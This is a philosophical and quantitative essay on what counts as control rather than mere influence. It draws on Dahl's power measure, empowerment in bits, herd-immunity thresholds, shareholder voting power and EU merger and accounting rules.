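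Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* that it uses to achieve the goal, although the two can overlap. They then give four requirements for being in control. A parcel company illustrates all of them:

- Goal-setting: the company must be able to choose its goals and replace them when they fail or stop being useful. If snow closes the roads, it may have to give up on next-day delivery.
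- A control loop: it must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over. It tracks its lorries, notices a delay and sends another driver.
- Requisite variety: it must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, as Ashby's law requires, including enough lorries for December.
- Goal alignment: its parts must not work against each other. If it pays drivers only for speed, they may leave parcels at the wrong doors.

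The loop and the capacity are means of keeping a situation in a preferred region, so the threshold definition already covers them. It also covers alignment, since drivers who pursue other goals are a disturbance from the company's point of view. The ability to set goals does add something to the definition. Chin and colleagues would therefore say, much as Dennett would, that the cabin owner whose thermostat has no dial has incomplete control. However, they require only the ability to set plausible goals, not power over every state.

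Chin and colleagues wrote their paper because discussions of losing control to AI seldom defined control. On their definition, people lose control when they can no longer set goals or reliably achieve them, and no AI has to gain control for this to happen. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence may be unable to decide cases properly even though no AI is directing it. They conclude that such losses do not require superintelligence and have long been possible. The threshold definition supports the same conclusion, because a flood of fake evidence is a disturbance that can raise the threshold above what the court's staff can manage.

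### Thermostats, bodies and markets

The accounts agree about most human cases but disagree about things that may not have aims. The table applies each account to a thermostat, a body that regulates its own temperature, and a wheat market.

| | Threshold definition | Shepherd | Kelley | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Controls the temperature for its owner | Has control, but not as an agent | Unclear | The owner has control, using the thermostat |
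| Body | Controls its temperature for the person | Has control, but the person does not exercise it | No control without an aim | No control unless it sets goals |
| Market | No control | Possibly has control | No control | Possibly has control |

Shepherd follows engineers and biologists, who say that a system has control if they can model it in terms of goal-states and processes that drive it towards those states. A thermostat fits this description without being an agent. Kelley doubts whether a heating system has aims at all or whether people merely talk as if it did. Any aims it does have may belong to the person who built it. Chin and colleagues argue that the thermostat sets no goals of its own, so the person who chose the temperature is in control.

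These answers make little difference while the owner is at home. But if the owner dies without heirs and the thermostat goes on heating the empty cabin, the thermostat still has control on Shepherd's view, while on the view of Chin and colleagues nobody controls the temperature any more. The threshold definition agrees with Chin and colleagues, but for a slightly different reason, which is that nobody prefers the region from 18 to 22 °C any more.

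A body keeps its temperature steady by shivering and sweating, usually without the person aiming at anything. Shepherd treats such processes as control by a part of the person, like the processing in the early visual system. The person can sometimes make them serve an aim. Kelley allows that if people eat in order to digest, and this aim explains their eating, their digestion may be an action of theirs, as losing weight can be. Even then, they do not control the stomach's particular contractions, because the aim does not explain those.

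In a market, a poor harvest raises the price of wheat. Buyers then use less and farmers plant more, which brings the price down again. This can happen without anyone having an aim about the price, so Kelley's first condition isn't met. The market also lacks control under the threshold definition, because it has no preferred region and acts for nobody in particular. Shepherd's looser description of control in engineering might include the market, if economists can treat the balance of supply and demand as a goal-state. But a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl might then qualify too, which suggests the description is too broad.

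The definition of control that Chin and colleagues give might include markets. They hold that observers can infer a goal from behaviour, and that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths although the field never explicitly set it. By the same reasoning, a market might have the goal of matching supply to demand. But the definition also requires that an entity be able to change its goals. Mathematicians can renegotiate what their field is for, but it is hard to see how a market could change its goal.

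A government can have an aim for the price of wheat even if the market has none. Suppose it wants to keep the price between £180 and £220 a tonne, and sells from a public store when the price gets too high. Some social theorists would deny that this is control, on the grounds that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. Chin and colleagues discuss this view and reply that if someone understands a system well enough to intervene in ways that reliably lead to the result they want, they control it, however imperfectly. Besides this understanding, the government needs enough wheat. With 3 million tonnes in store, it can make up a shortfall of 2 million, but if the harvest falls short by 5 million, the price may rise above £220 whatever the government intends.

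## The view that control is only a degree of influence

Many people would say that a government with 3 million tonnes of wheat in storage has some control over the price, and that one with 5 million tonnes would have more. On this view, control is a matter of degree, and there is no threshold at which influence becomes control. Other writers reject the threshold because they think nobody ever does more than influence a person or a society.

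### Power as a difference in probability

The best-known measure of this kind comes from political science. Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts from the idea that A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do something B would not have done anyway. A policeman has power over drivers if he makes them turn at a junction where most would go straight on. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway. The baseline clause in the threshold definition makes the same comparison.

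Dahl measures the amount of power as

M = p₁ - p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. Suppose that Dahl's student Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the son, who would have stayed, goes swimming.

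Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, though he grants that other purposes require distinguishing them. Psychologists measure how much control a person actually has by the same difference in probability, which they write as ΔP. In a typical experiment, people choose whether to press a button and then see whether a light comes on. If it comes on 75 per cent of the time whether or not they press, they have no control over it. If it comes on 75 per cent of the time when they press and 25 per cent when they don't, their control is 0.5.

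M and the threshold definition can give very different results. The table assumes a required reliability of 90 per cent and includes two of Dahl's cases and two invented ones.

| Case | p₁ | p₂ | M | Control at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl's threat gets Jones to read the book | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Yes |
| A salesman sells to a customer who would not have bought | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | No |
| A President's television appeal gets the Senate to raise taxes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | No |
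| A watchman gets a warehouse through the year without a theft | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 | Yes |

We can answer the question from M alone only when M is large. If M is at least 0.9, then p₁ is at least 0.9, because p₂ cannot be negative, and p₂ is at most 0.1, because p₁ cannot exceed 1. The same reasoning works for any required reliability above one half. When M is smaller, we also need to know the values of p₁ and p₂.

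The watchman is an awkward case for the threshold definition. He counts as having control and the salesman does not, even though he has far less effect than the salesman and most of the warehouse's safety comes from its quiet location. This is defensible if the owner's insurer requires a 90 per cent chance of a year without theft, because the warehouse meets that standard only with the watchman there. But telling the owner that the watchman controls the risk of theft would be misleading without adding that he reduces it by only five percentage points.

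### The difficulty of comparing amounts

If control is a quantity, we should be able to say who has more of it. Dahl found that we can do this only in limited cases. He could almost certainly get each of ten students to come to a Friday afternoon examination when they would rather have left for New York. The New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought it impossible to say whether he or the police had more power unless we treat students and drivers as comparable. Power varies in its scope, in the number of people it affects and in how much it changes the probability of their actions, and he knew of no satisfying way to combine these into one scale.

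Measuring M is also difficult in practice. Dahl, James March and a third co-author ranked 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate's votes from 1946 to 1954. Ideally, they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it or did nothing. If the bill's chances of passing in these cases are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the senator's influence is p₁ - p₃ when working for the bill and p₃ - p₂ when working against it. The sum is p₁ - p₂, so p₃, the chance when the senator does nothing, cancels out. This was convenient because no systematic record existed of what senators did before a vote, and the researchers had to infer it from the senators' votes.

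That substitution led to what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position beforehand, correctly guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it will always be on the winning side. The method would rank this senator at the top because the senator's votes correlate perfectly with the outcomes, even though the Senate influences the senator and not the other way round. Kennaway's simulated controllers are the opposite case, since they strongly influenced the variable they controlled but had almost no correlation with it.

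The rankings also depended on the subject. Senator Byrd was in the top group on tax and economic policy but in the bottom group on foreign policy, a difference that a single figure for his influence over the Senate would have hidden.

### Influence in bits

Dahl's measure works best for a yes-or-no outcome. Philosophers of science have a related concept, causal specificity, for outcomes with many possible values. James Woodward illustrates it with a radio. The on/off switch affects whether we hear anything, but the tuning dial affects which of many stations we hear. The dial is the more specific cause, because its many positions correspond to many different results.

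Paul Griffiths and his co-authors measure specificity as the mutual information between a cause C, which someone sets from outside, and its effect E:

I(C; E) = H(E) - H(E|C)

H is again uncertainty in bits, and H(E|C) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once we know how the cause was set. Suppose a heater has four settings, each equally likely to be chosen and each giving a different temperature. The temperature then has an uncertainty of 2 bits, and knowing the setting removes all of it, so the specificity is 2 bits. If the dial is so worn that three settings give the same temperature, the specificity falls to 0.81 bits.

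In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a similar measure called empowerment, which they described as a universal measure of control. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later senses. Unlike specificity with equally likely settings, empowerment is calculated with whichever mix of actions carries the most information. For the worn dial, that means choosing the odd setting half the time, which makes the two temperatures equally likely and gives an empowerment of 1 bit.

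When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. A person in the middle of an empty room who can step in any of four directions or stay put can reach 5 positions, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In a corner they can reach only 3, which gives 1.58 bits, and in a locked cupboard their empowerment is zero. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. A light switch that always works gives its user 1 bit, but one that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten gives 0.53 bits.

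In both measures, control increases smoothly from zero, with no point at which it begins.

### An experiment on the sense of control

*Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) tested a version of empowerment on people. It defines the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has yet announced. For each state an agent might want to reach, the measure takes the agent's chance of getting there with the best available action. A parameter, ℓ, determines whether the measure favours states the agent can certainly reach or states it might reach.

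Seventy-one participants learned a game set in virtual rooms of nine squares. A gold coin appears at random in one of the outer squares, and the player collects it if the chosen action leads there. Rooms differ in how many actions they offer and in how many places each action might lead. On each of 132 trials, participants chose which of two rooms they would prefer for collecting gold. They knew the experimenter would then pick the best action available in that room.

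In one room, there are two actions, and each always leads to its own square. In another room, each of the two actions leads at random to one of four squares, so that together they cover all eight outer squares. The chance of collecting the coin is one in four in both rooms. Someone who values certainty will prefer the first room because two squares can always be reached reliably, while someone who values possibility will prefer the second because there is always a chance of reaching the coin.

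The new measure best explained the choices of 50 participants overall, with a normalised accuracy of over 80 per cent. A simple count of the available actions did better for 17 of them, and a model with a separate value for each room did better for 4. About two thirds of the participants favoured possible reachability and a third favoured certain reachability.

This is fairly good evidence that a graded measure can predict such choices, but only weak evidence about the concept of control. Modirshanechi and colleagues asked participants which room they preferred for collecting gold, not which room gave them more control. A person could choose a room because it felt less risky or more exciting. The researchers also fitted ℓ to each person, which makes accurate predictions easier. And the experiment concerns the sense of control, which people can have without having control.

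The differences among participants also make it harder to treat control as one quantity. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that earlier measures each captured just one of three things: the number of distinct actions, the number of states the agent can certainly reach, or the number it might reach. If these measures rank two rooms differently, anyone who says control is a matter of degree also has to say which quantity they mean.

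### More influence without more control

None of these measures of information depends on what the agent wants, so a person can have more influence and still be worse off. Suppose one cabin has a thermostat that its owner can switch on or off, and another has a heater with fixed settings of 0, 5.6 and 11.2 kW. The temperature outside varies from -10 to +10 °C, and both owners want 18 to 22 °C inside. Switching the thermostat on or off makes the first cabin comfortable or cold, and these two distinct results give an empowerment of 1 bit. The heater's three settings give temperatures of -10 to 10 °C, 18 to 38 °C and 46 to 66 °C, which do not overlap, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. The second owner has more influence in this sense but is comfortable on only one day in five, while the first can be comfortable every day.

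Measuring influence by its size has the same problem. A heater stuck at 5.6 kW warms its cabin by 28 °C every day, while a thermostat that holds the cabin at 18 °C warms it by only 18 °C on average. By this measure, the stuck heater has more influence, although it usually makes the cabin too hot.

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* gives another graded account, in which people have control to the degree that they can reduce the range of outcomes. This is closer to keeping a situation in a preferred region, but it does not specify which outcomes should remain. The owner of an adjustable 2 kW heater could run it at full power whenever it is below freezing outside and leave it off otherwise. The cabin's temperature would then range from 0 to 10 °C instead of from -10 to 10 °C, which is half the range, but the cabin would never be comfortable.

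A defender of the graded view can avoid these results by applying Dahl's measure to the preferred region. If the outcome is "the cabin is between 18 and 22 °C", M is 0.2 for the stuck heater and 1 for the thermostat, which ranks them correctly. This is a natural use of the measure because it always concerns a particular response. However, Dahl does not require A to want that response. The researcher decides which direction counts as positive, and M is the same whether or not A intended the effect.

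This change removes much of the disagreement, because both sides now need to specify the same things and both compare the result with the baseline. They still disagree about whether to require a particular level of reliability before using the word "control".

### Can one person control another?

The second objection to a threshold is that nobody's influence over another person ever reaches it. Control, as plex defines it, is influence that continues when the other person pushes back. A critic of this definition argued in an online discussion that to control something is to determine its behaviour. No one can fully determine what another person does, so the critic considered the idea of controlling a person confused. In the critic's view, we can only influence people to some degree, and our ability to predict the effects is limited.

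In reply, plex agreed that control as complete determination is a confused idea, at least outside very simple physical or mathematical settings. But plex wanted to keep the word for persistent influence, because there are far fewer words than useful concepts and reserving "control" for something that doesn't exist would waste one.

This reply is about which use of the word is more helpful. The critic's argument also has a problem, because it depends on the word "fully" and so requires 100 per cent reliability. That standard would rule out control over most objects too, so the argument shows nothing special about people.

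"Fully" also suggests that a controller must determine everything about a person's behaviour. The threshold definition requires only enough influence to keep the situation in a preferred region, which may concern a single thing. Suppose that each of Dahl's ten students has a 99 per cent chance of coming to the examination, independently of the others, so the chance that all ten come is about 90 per cent. If that is reliable enough and they would otherwise have left for the weekend, Dahl controls whether they all attend. He does not control what they write, and he has hardly any influence on what they think of him.

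The critic's point about prediction is stronger. Unlike a cabin, a person can notice an attempt at control and look for a way round it. Jones might read a summary of the book, or drop the course. For Dahl, these countermoves are disturbances, and they are harder to anticipate than the weather because they depend on what he does. The father who wanted his lawn mown had the opposite effect on his son to the one he wanted. Someone who cannot predict how others will respond may therefore have great influence over them but no control. This makes control over people rarer than those who seek it may think, but not impossible.

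### Can outsiders control a society?

Followers of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann make a more theoretical version of the objection. Luhmann held that society consists of communications, not people. *Mind the Gap!* (2023), a paper that applies his theory to explanations of AI decisions, places human beings in the environment of communication. It holds that nobody can steer communication and that communication has no single point of control.

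The theory treats social systems as *autopoietic*, meaning they continually produce themselves out of their own operations. An event outside the system may set off a change, but the system's own structure determines what the change is. A new law, for example, changes a company only through the way its managers and lawyers interpret the law in the company's own terms. Watson (2025), in *Observing the Environment of Technology*, describes technology as a closed system of this kind, which maintains its structures through feedback loops with human agency and the needs of society.

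According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec (2025) argue that external agents can only "perturb" a system, and they call control a fantasy that is collapsing. They compare political systems to turbulent ecologies, shaped by their history and "prone to sudden phase-shifts". Instead of control, they recommend "attunement", which means intervening in ways that make sense within the system's own logic.

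Chin and colleagues point out that attunement closely resembles control. It involves observing how a system works, shaping its conditions and perturbing it, instead of commanding it. They call almost the same methods indirect control, in which someone steers others by setting constraints and incentives. Chin and colleagues see the dispute as largely one of framing, since they emphasise the capacity that remains while Watson and Brezovec emphasise the limits on outsiders. But Chin and colleagues think that if we gave up the word "control", we could no longer distinguish someone who can steer a system towards a goal from someone who cannot.

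Even if a system determines its own response, it can still be controlled, because the threshold definition concerns how reliably an effect occurs, not how it comes about. An anaesthetist relies on the patient's own nervous system to respond to a drug, but can still keep the patient unconscious throughout an operation. Jones decides for himself whether to read the book, and Dahl's threat is only one of the things he considers, but the chance that he reads it is 99 per cent.

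Closure also fails to explain why control over societies varies so much. Some governments keep prices stable for decades and others do not, and the same government may succeed in one decade and fail in the next. If every social system is closed, closure cannot explain these differences. Some failures have a more ordinary explanation, such as a government's own decision to open its economy to foreign capital, which may make the economy harder to manage.

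The warning about sudden shifts is more useful. If a political system can change abruptly, twenty quiet years are poor evidence that a government could keep order in the next crisis, because those years did not include the disturbances that matter most. A claim to control a society is therefore more credible when the period is short, the preferred region is wide and the claimed reliability is modest.

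### What a yes or no leaves out

Even if people sometimes have control, a defender of the graded view can object that any line between influence and control is arbitrary. In the cabin, meeting a 90 per cent requirement takes a 5.2 kW heater, while certainty takes 5.6 kW. People who disagree about the requirement will disagree about heaters between those two figures, but they will agree that a 2 kW heater is too weak and that an adjustable 6 kW heater is strong enough. A vague border does not make the difference between influence and control unreal, just as there are still children even though childhood ends at no exact age.

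Sometimes control looks partial because someone can control one thing but not another. Chin and colleagues hold that control is not binary, partly because someone can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. A government may be unable to keep the price of wheat below £220 a tonne but still be able to ensure that nobody goes hungry, by handing out bread. Saying which of the two it can do is more informative than saying it has "partial control" of the food supply.

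Near the threshold, however, the graded view has a clear advantage. If control requires a comfortable cabin on at least 90 per cent of days, an adjustable 5.3 kW heater gives its owner control and a 5.1 kW heater does not, although the two percentages are close, at 92.5 and 87.5. The 5.1 kW heater is then in the same category as the 2 kW heater, which keeps the cabin comfortable on 10 per cent of days. Someone choosing a heater would do better to ask for the percentages with and without it, and compare them with the percentage they need.

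## Where the threshold comes from: epidemics, shareholdings and competition law

The threshold between influence and control is sometimes a convention. The owner of a cabin might require a heater that keeps it comfortable on 90 per cent of days, but another owner might pick 80 or 99, and nothing about the cabin changes abruptly at any of these figures. Other situations, such as the well-understood case of epidemics, do change abruptly at a certain level of influence, whatever threshold anyone has chosen.

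### The turning point of an epidemic

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people to whom each infected person passes a disease, and R₀ for its value when nobody is immune. Textbooks commonly put R₀ for measles between 12 and 18. If it is 15 and 80 per cent of people are immune, 12 of the 15 people each case would otherwise infect are protected, and R falls to 3. Immunity then has a great deal of influence, because it prevents four fifths of the infections each case would cause. But the outbreak still grows, from 1 case to 3, then 9, 27 and 81.

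In general, if a share v of the population is immune,

R = R₀(1 - v)

The outbreak shrinks if R is less than 1. This requires 1 - v to be less than 1/R₀, so v must be greater than

1 - 1/R₀

When R₀ is 15, this is 14/15, or 93.3 per cent. The table starts with 100 cases and assumes there are always enough people left to infect.

| Share immune | R | New cases after ten rounds of infection |
|---|---|---|
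| 80% | 3 | 5.9 million |
| 90% | 1.5 | 5,767 |
| 93% | 1.05 | 163 |
| 94% | 0.9 | 35 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 6 |

Going from 93 to 94 per cent turns a growing outbreak into a shrinking one, although it protects no more people than going from 80 to 81. At 94 per cent, a single imported case leads on average to 1/(1 - R) = 10 cases in total, including itself. At 93 per cent, an outbreak that takes hold continues until too few people can still catch the disease to keep it growing. In a city of a million, a standard model gives about 6,600 cases.

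Many outbreaks don't take hold, because the first person may happen to infect nobody. The turning point is where a large outbreak becomes possible, not where it becomes likely. Suppose the number of people each case infects varies at random around R, following a Poisson distribution. The probability z that one imported case starts a large outbreak then satisfies

1 - z = e^(-Rz)

At 93 per cent immunity, z is only about 9 per cent. Health officials still have to decide how reliably they want to prevent large outbreaks, but their choice hardly affects the immunity they need. For a 90 per cent chance of preventing one after a single imported case, they need 93.0 per cent of people to be immune. A 95 per cent chance requires 93.2 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance requires 93.3 per cent, which to one decimal place is also the immunity needed for certainty. In the cabin, by contrast, the required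 power rises steadily with the required reliability.

The formula assumes that people are equally likely to catch and spread the disease, that they mix at random, and that immunity is complete and evenly spread. Suppose a tenth of a city's people live in a community where 68 per cent are immune, and 98 per cent of people elsewhere in the city are. The city's average is 95 per cent, which is above the threshold. But if members of that community mostly meet each other, R among them is 15 × 0.32 = 4.8, and an outbreak there will grow quickly.

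The share of people vaccinated also differs from the share who are immune. If a vaccine protects 97 per cent of those who receive it, 96.2 per cent of the population must be vaccinated to reach the threshold. If it protects only 93 per cent, vaccinating everybody leaves R at 1.05, so the vaccine greatly influences the spread of the disease but cannot stop it by itself.

R₀ is also hard to measure, and it varies with how people live. The threshold is 91.7 per cent if R₀ is 12, and 94.4 per cent if it is 18. So the threshold does not depend on anyone's choice of standard, but it varies between populations and over time, and officials know it only roughly.

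### An acceptable level of disease

Public-health officials usually define control by an acceptable level of disease rather than by whether R is below 1. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* reports that the Dahlem Workshop, a 1997 meeting of specialists, distinguished control from more ambitious goals. The workshop defined control as deliberately reducing a disease to "a locally acceptable level", with continued measures needed to keep it there. The level can be one of new cases, existing cases, illness or deaths. The Carter Center, a charity that works against several infectious diseases, uses the same definition.

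The workshop's definition is close to the threshold definition. The acceptable level of disease sets the preferred region, and the need for continued measures corresponds to the baseline clause, since the disease would return if the measures stopped. But the workshop's definition has no reliability level, and it leaves the choice of region to local judgement.

A country can have control in this sense without ever reaching the turning point. Suppose it has 100,000 births and 100,000 deaths a year, and fully protects a share v of its newborns against measles. In the long run, each case must infect one other on average, or the number of cases would keep rising or falling. This happens when one person in 15 can still catch the disease. If death is equally likely at every age, about 6,700 of those who die each year have never become immune. Everyone else who was not vaccinated catches measles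 at some point, so the average number of cases a year is

100,000(1 - v - 1/15)

Without vaccination, there are about 93,300 measles cases a year. Vaccinating 80 per cent of newborns reduces this to 13,300, and vaccinating 90 per cent reduces it to 3,300. Above 93.3 per cent, the disease dies out unless someone brings it back in. The yearly figures are averages, since measles tends to come in waves.

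At 80 per cent coverage, vaccination has cut cases by 86 per cent, but the virus still circulates. A health ministry that accepts 15,000 cases a year has control of measles at that coverage, while one that accepts only 5,000 does not have control until coverage reaches 88.3 per cent. Both ministries face the same turning point but have chosen different acceptable levels.

That choice depends partly on what else the money could fund. Dowdle explains that health resources are limited, so governments have to compare an eradication programme with other health measures, with spending outside health, and with continuing to control the disease. Sanitation and health services also differ between regions, so eliminating a disease may be feasible in one but not another. Both the cost of reducing a disease and the level people find acceptable can therefore vary from place to place.

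The workshop's more ambitious goals, elimination and eradication, leave less room to choose a threshold. Elimination means reducing a disease, or infection by a particular agent, to zero in a defined area, with continued measures to keep it there. Eradication, as with smallpox, means permanently reducing infection to zero worldwide, after which measures are no longer needed. But even "elimination" can allow an acceptable level of disease. In 1997, the World Health Assembly called for eliminating lymphatic filariasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, "as a public health problem", which leaves open how many cases are acceptable.

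Under the threshold definition, health workers controlled smallpox while they were vaccinating people, because they could keep its level down in places where it would otherwise have risen. Now that the disease has been eradicated, it stays at zero without vaccination, so nobody controls its absence, just as nobody controls the sunrise. The workshop reserved the word "extinction" for an agent that no longer exists even in laboratories, and gave no example. Anyone who still holds the smallpox virus has something left to control, which is whether it gets out.

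Some diseases, such as tetanus, have no turning point. Tetanus bacteria live in soil and enter through wounds, and people do not catch the disease from each other. Vaccinating a thousand more people therefore prevents about the same number of cases whether 20 or 90 per cent of the population is already protected. Officials can still reduce tetanus to an acceptable level, and the workshop gives tetanus in newborns as its example of a disease to eliminate in a given area. But the remaining cases will not die out by themselves unless vaccination protects everyone at risk.

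### Winning a shareholders' vote

Companies also have a turning point, because a shareholder with more than half the votes wins every ordinary resolution. But many large companies have no such shareholder, and economists have long disagreed about when a smaller stake amounts to control. A common method is to choose a fixed percentage. In *Minority Control*, Leech (1999) applied several percentages to 444 large British companies without a majority owner. The largest shareholder had more than 10 per cent in 259 of them, more than 20 per cent in 134, and more than 30 per cent in 49. So 58, 30 or 11 per cent of the companies had a controlling shareholder, depending on the threshold chosen.

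Such choices affect what researchers conclude. Cubbin and Leech (1980), in *On the size of a Controlling Share-holding*, were not surprised that studies of who controls companies disagreed, because the studies used very different criteria, as well as different samples and variables.

Cubbin and Leech (1983), in *The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control*, proposed a measure that also accounts for the other shareholders. Their *degree of control* is the probability that the largest shareholder wins a contested vote if each of the others votes for or against independently and with equal probability.

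A normal approximation makes this easy to calculate. Let w be the largest shareholder's stake, as a fraction of all votes, and let H be the sum of the squares of the other stakes. On average, half of the other votes go the largest shareholder's way, so the expected total on that side is

w + (1 - w)/2 = 1/2 + w/2

The expected margin above one half is w/2. Another shareholder with a stake wᵢ contributes either wᵢ or nothing, which has a variance of wᵢ²/4. The variances add up to H/4, so the standard deviation of the total is √H/2. The largest shareholder loses only if chance removes the whole margin. Dividing the margin by the standard deviation gives

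degree of control ≈ Φ(w/√H)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a bell curve is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

| Largest stake | Other shareholders | w/√H | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 with 0.1% each | 7.07 | almost exactly 100% |
| 20% | 8 with 10% each | 0.71 | 76% |
| 5% | 950 with 0.1% each | 1.62 | 95% |

A shareholder with a 20 per cent stake is almost certain to win a vote in one company but has about a three-in-four chance in another. Small shareholders who vote independently largely cancel each other out, whereas eight large ones often do not. By this measure, a 5 per cent stake in a company with very dispersed ownership therefore gives more control than a 20 per cent stake alongside eight large holders.

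The approximation is less accurate when there are few other shareholders. With eight of them, the largest holder wins outright 64 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent of votes end in a tie. If we count each tie as half a win, the figure rises to 75 per cent, close to the approximate result.

A degree of control of 50 per cent means no influence, since someone without shares would also be on the winning side half the time. *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance* (Leech, 2001) uses a related index, twice the degree of control minus one, which is the fraction of possible votes in which the shareholder can change the result. This index also equals Dahl's measure of power, which is the chance of a motion passing when the shareholder supports it minus the chance when the shareholder opposes it. For the 5 per cent stake in the table, the index is about 0.9.

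Leech applied the index to the same 444 companies, using shareholdings recorded in 1985 and 1986. The largest shareholder in Sun Life had 22 per cent of the votes and an index of over 99 per cent. The largest in Liberty also had about 22 per cent, but so did the second largest, and each had an index of only about 50 per cent. A 31 per cent stake in Securicor had an index of over 99 per cent, while a stake of about the same size in Bulgin had an index of 86 per cent because another shareholder had 22 per cent. A fixed rule of 20 or 30 per cent would have treated the two companies in each pair alike.

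The measure improves on a fixed percentage, but it doesn't tell us where control begins. If all the other shareholders have 0.1 per cent each, the stake required for each reliability level is as follows:

| Required chance of winning | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 7.1% |
| 99.9% | 9.3% |

Within this range, voting outcomes change gradually as the stake grows. Requiring 99 per cent rather than 95 raises the necessary stake by 40 per cent, and neither requirement rests on a mistake about the company. Leech counts a group of shareholders as having control when its index is very close to 1, and tries cut-offs of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. Even by the strictest cut-off, the six largest shareholders voting together would control over three quarters of the companies. That result is fairly robust, but the cut-off can still decide how an individual company is classified.

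The majority rule creates a sharp threshold when the opposition is concentrated. If a company has only two shareholders, one with 49 per cent and one with 51, the smaller shareholder gets what they want only when the other agrees, which is half the time under random voting. If the smaller shareholder buys 2 per cent of the shares from the other, they win every vote. In a company with thousands of small shareholders, crossing 50 per cent hardly matters, because the largest holder was already almost certain to win. It only guarantees that they also win in the unlikely case that nearly everyone else unites against them.

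That case may not be so unlikely, which is the main weakness of the measure. Suppose half of the 800 small shareholders in the first company follow the same adviser and so act as one block with 40 per cent of the votes. The shareholder with 20 per cent then wins when the adviser agrees and almost always loses when the adviser disagrees. The degree of control falls from near certainty to about 50 per cent, although nobody has bought or sold a share.

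Leech treats random voting as a convenient assumption for calculating power in the abstract, not a description of how shareholders behave. He argues that it suits decisions where nobody can be sure which option is better, such as choosing between two chief executives with similar records. It does not suit cases where all shareholders want the same thing, or where the largest one wants to profit at the others' expense. These include some of the cases where people most want to know who controls a company. Under the threshold definition, the other shareholders' votes are the disturbance, so a claim of control is no more reliable than the assumptions about how they vote.

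### Decisive influence in law

Courts and regulators need a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability, because a legal duty usually either applies or does not. In the European Union, companies must notify the European Commission of large mergers and takeovers before carrying them out. The rules apply when control of a business changes on a lasting basis. Article 3(2) of the Merger Regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), defines control as rights, contracts or any other means that confer "the possibility of exercising decisive influence".

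Here too control is a strong kind of influence, but the article gives no percentage. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), which explains the rules to companies, calls the test largely qualitative. The Commission does not have to show that anyone exercises the influence or will do so, but the possibility of exercising it must be effective. A person can therefore have control without using it, and may even acquire it without intending to, for instance by inheriting shares. So controlling a company under this law does not require the aim that Kelley requires for controlling a movement.

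A company can gain decisive influence over another by economic as well as legal means. In exceptional cases, a supplier may gain it over a customer through a very important long-term contract or loan, combined with structural links between them. A franchise agreement normally does not give the franchisor decisive influence, because the franchisee runs the business on its own account. A contract that gives one company control over another's management and resources has to last long enough. In one hotel case, the Commission considered 10 to 15 years sufficient but three years too short.

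The European Commission has also changed one of its thresholds. Sometimes two companies agree to control a business jointly at first and then give one of them sole control. The Commission used to treat a start-up period of up to three years as transitional. In the 2008 notice, it decided that this was too long to rule out an effect on the market, and generally reduced the limit to one year. Some limit makes sense because a longer period of joint control is more likely to affect competition. But nothing in a market changes suddenly after exactly one year, so 11 or 14 months would have worked about as well.

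Elsewhere, the same law uses numerical thresholds. One of its tests for whether a merger is large enough to be covered requires the companies to have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them to have more than €250 million each within the Union. A group's turnover includes that of any business in which a company owns more than half the capital, can exercise more than half the votes, can appoint more than half the board, or has the right to manage the business's affairs. Most of these tests are easy to apply from documents, but establishing "decisive influence" can require an investigation.

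International accounting standards distinguish control from "significant influence". Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a company if it has power over the company's activities, is exposed to the company's gains and losses, and can use its power to affect them. The investor must then include the whole company in its group accounts. Under IAS 28, an investor has significant influence if it can take part in the company's financial and operating decisions without controlling them. The standard presumes that an investor with at least 20 per cent of the votes has significant influence, unless the investor can clearly show otherwise, and that an investor with less does not. Control has no equivalent percentage and is a matter of judgement.

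That judgement can make a large difference to the accounts. Suppose a company with sales of £100 million has a 45 per cent stake in another with sales of £80 million. If the stake gives it control, the group reports sales of £180 million, less anything the two companies sold to each other. If it has only significant influence, it reports sales of £100 million and a separate line for its share of the other company's profit. Yet the two cases may differ only in who holds the other 55 per cent. If thousands of small shareholders hold it, the company will win practically every vote, but if two shareholders hold 27.5 per cent each, it needs at least one of them to agree.

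Lawmakers want a clear line mainly so that people can know their duties beforehand. The European Commission says its notice is meant to help companies work out whether the rules apply before they contact the Commission. A numerical threshold also makes it harder for officials to treat similar companies differently, and makes disputes cheaper to settle. But it will misclassify some cases, and it will misclassify more when the facts vary more between cases with the same percentage.

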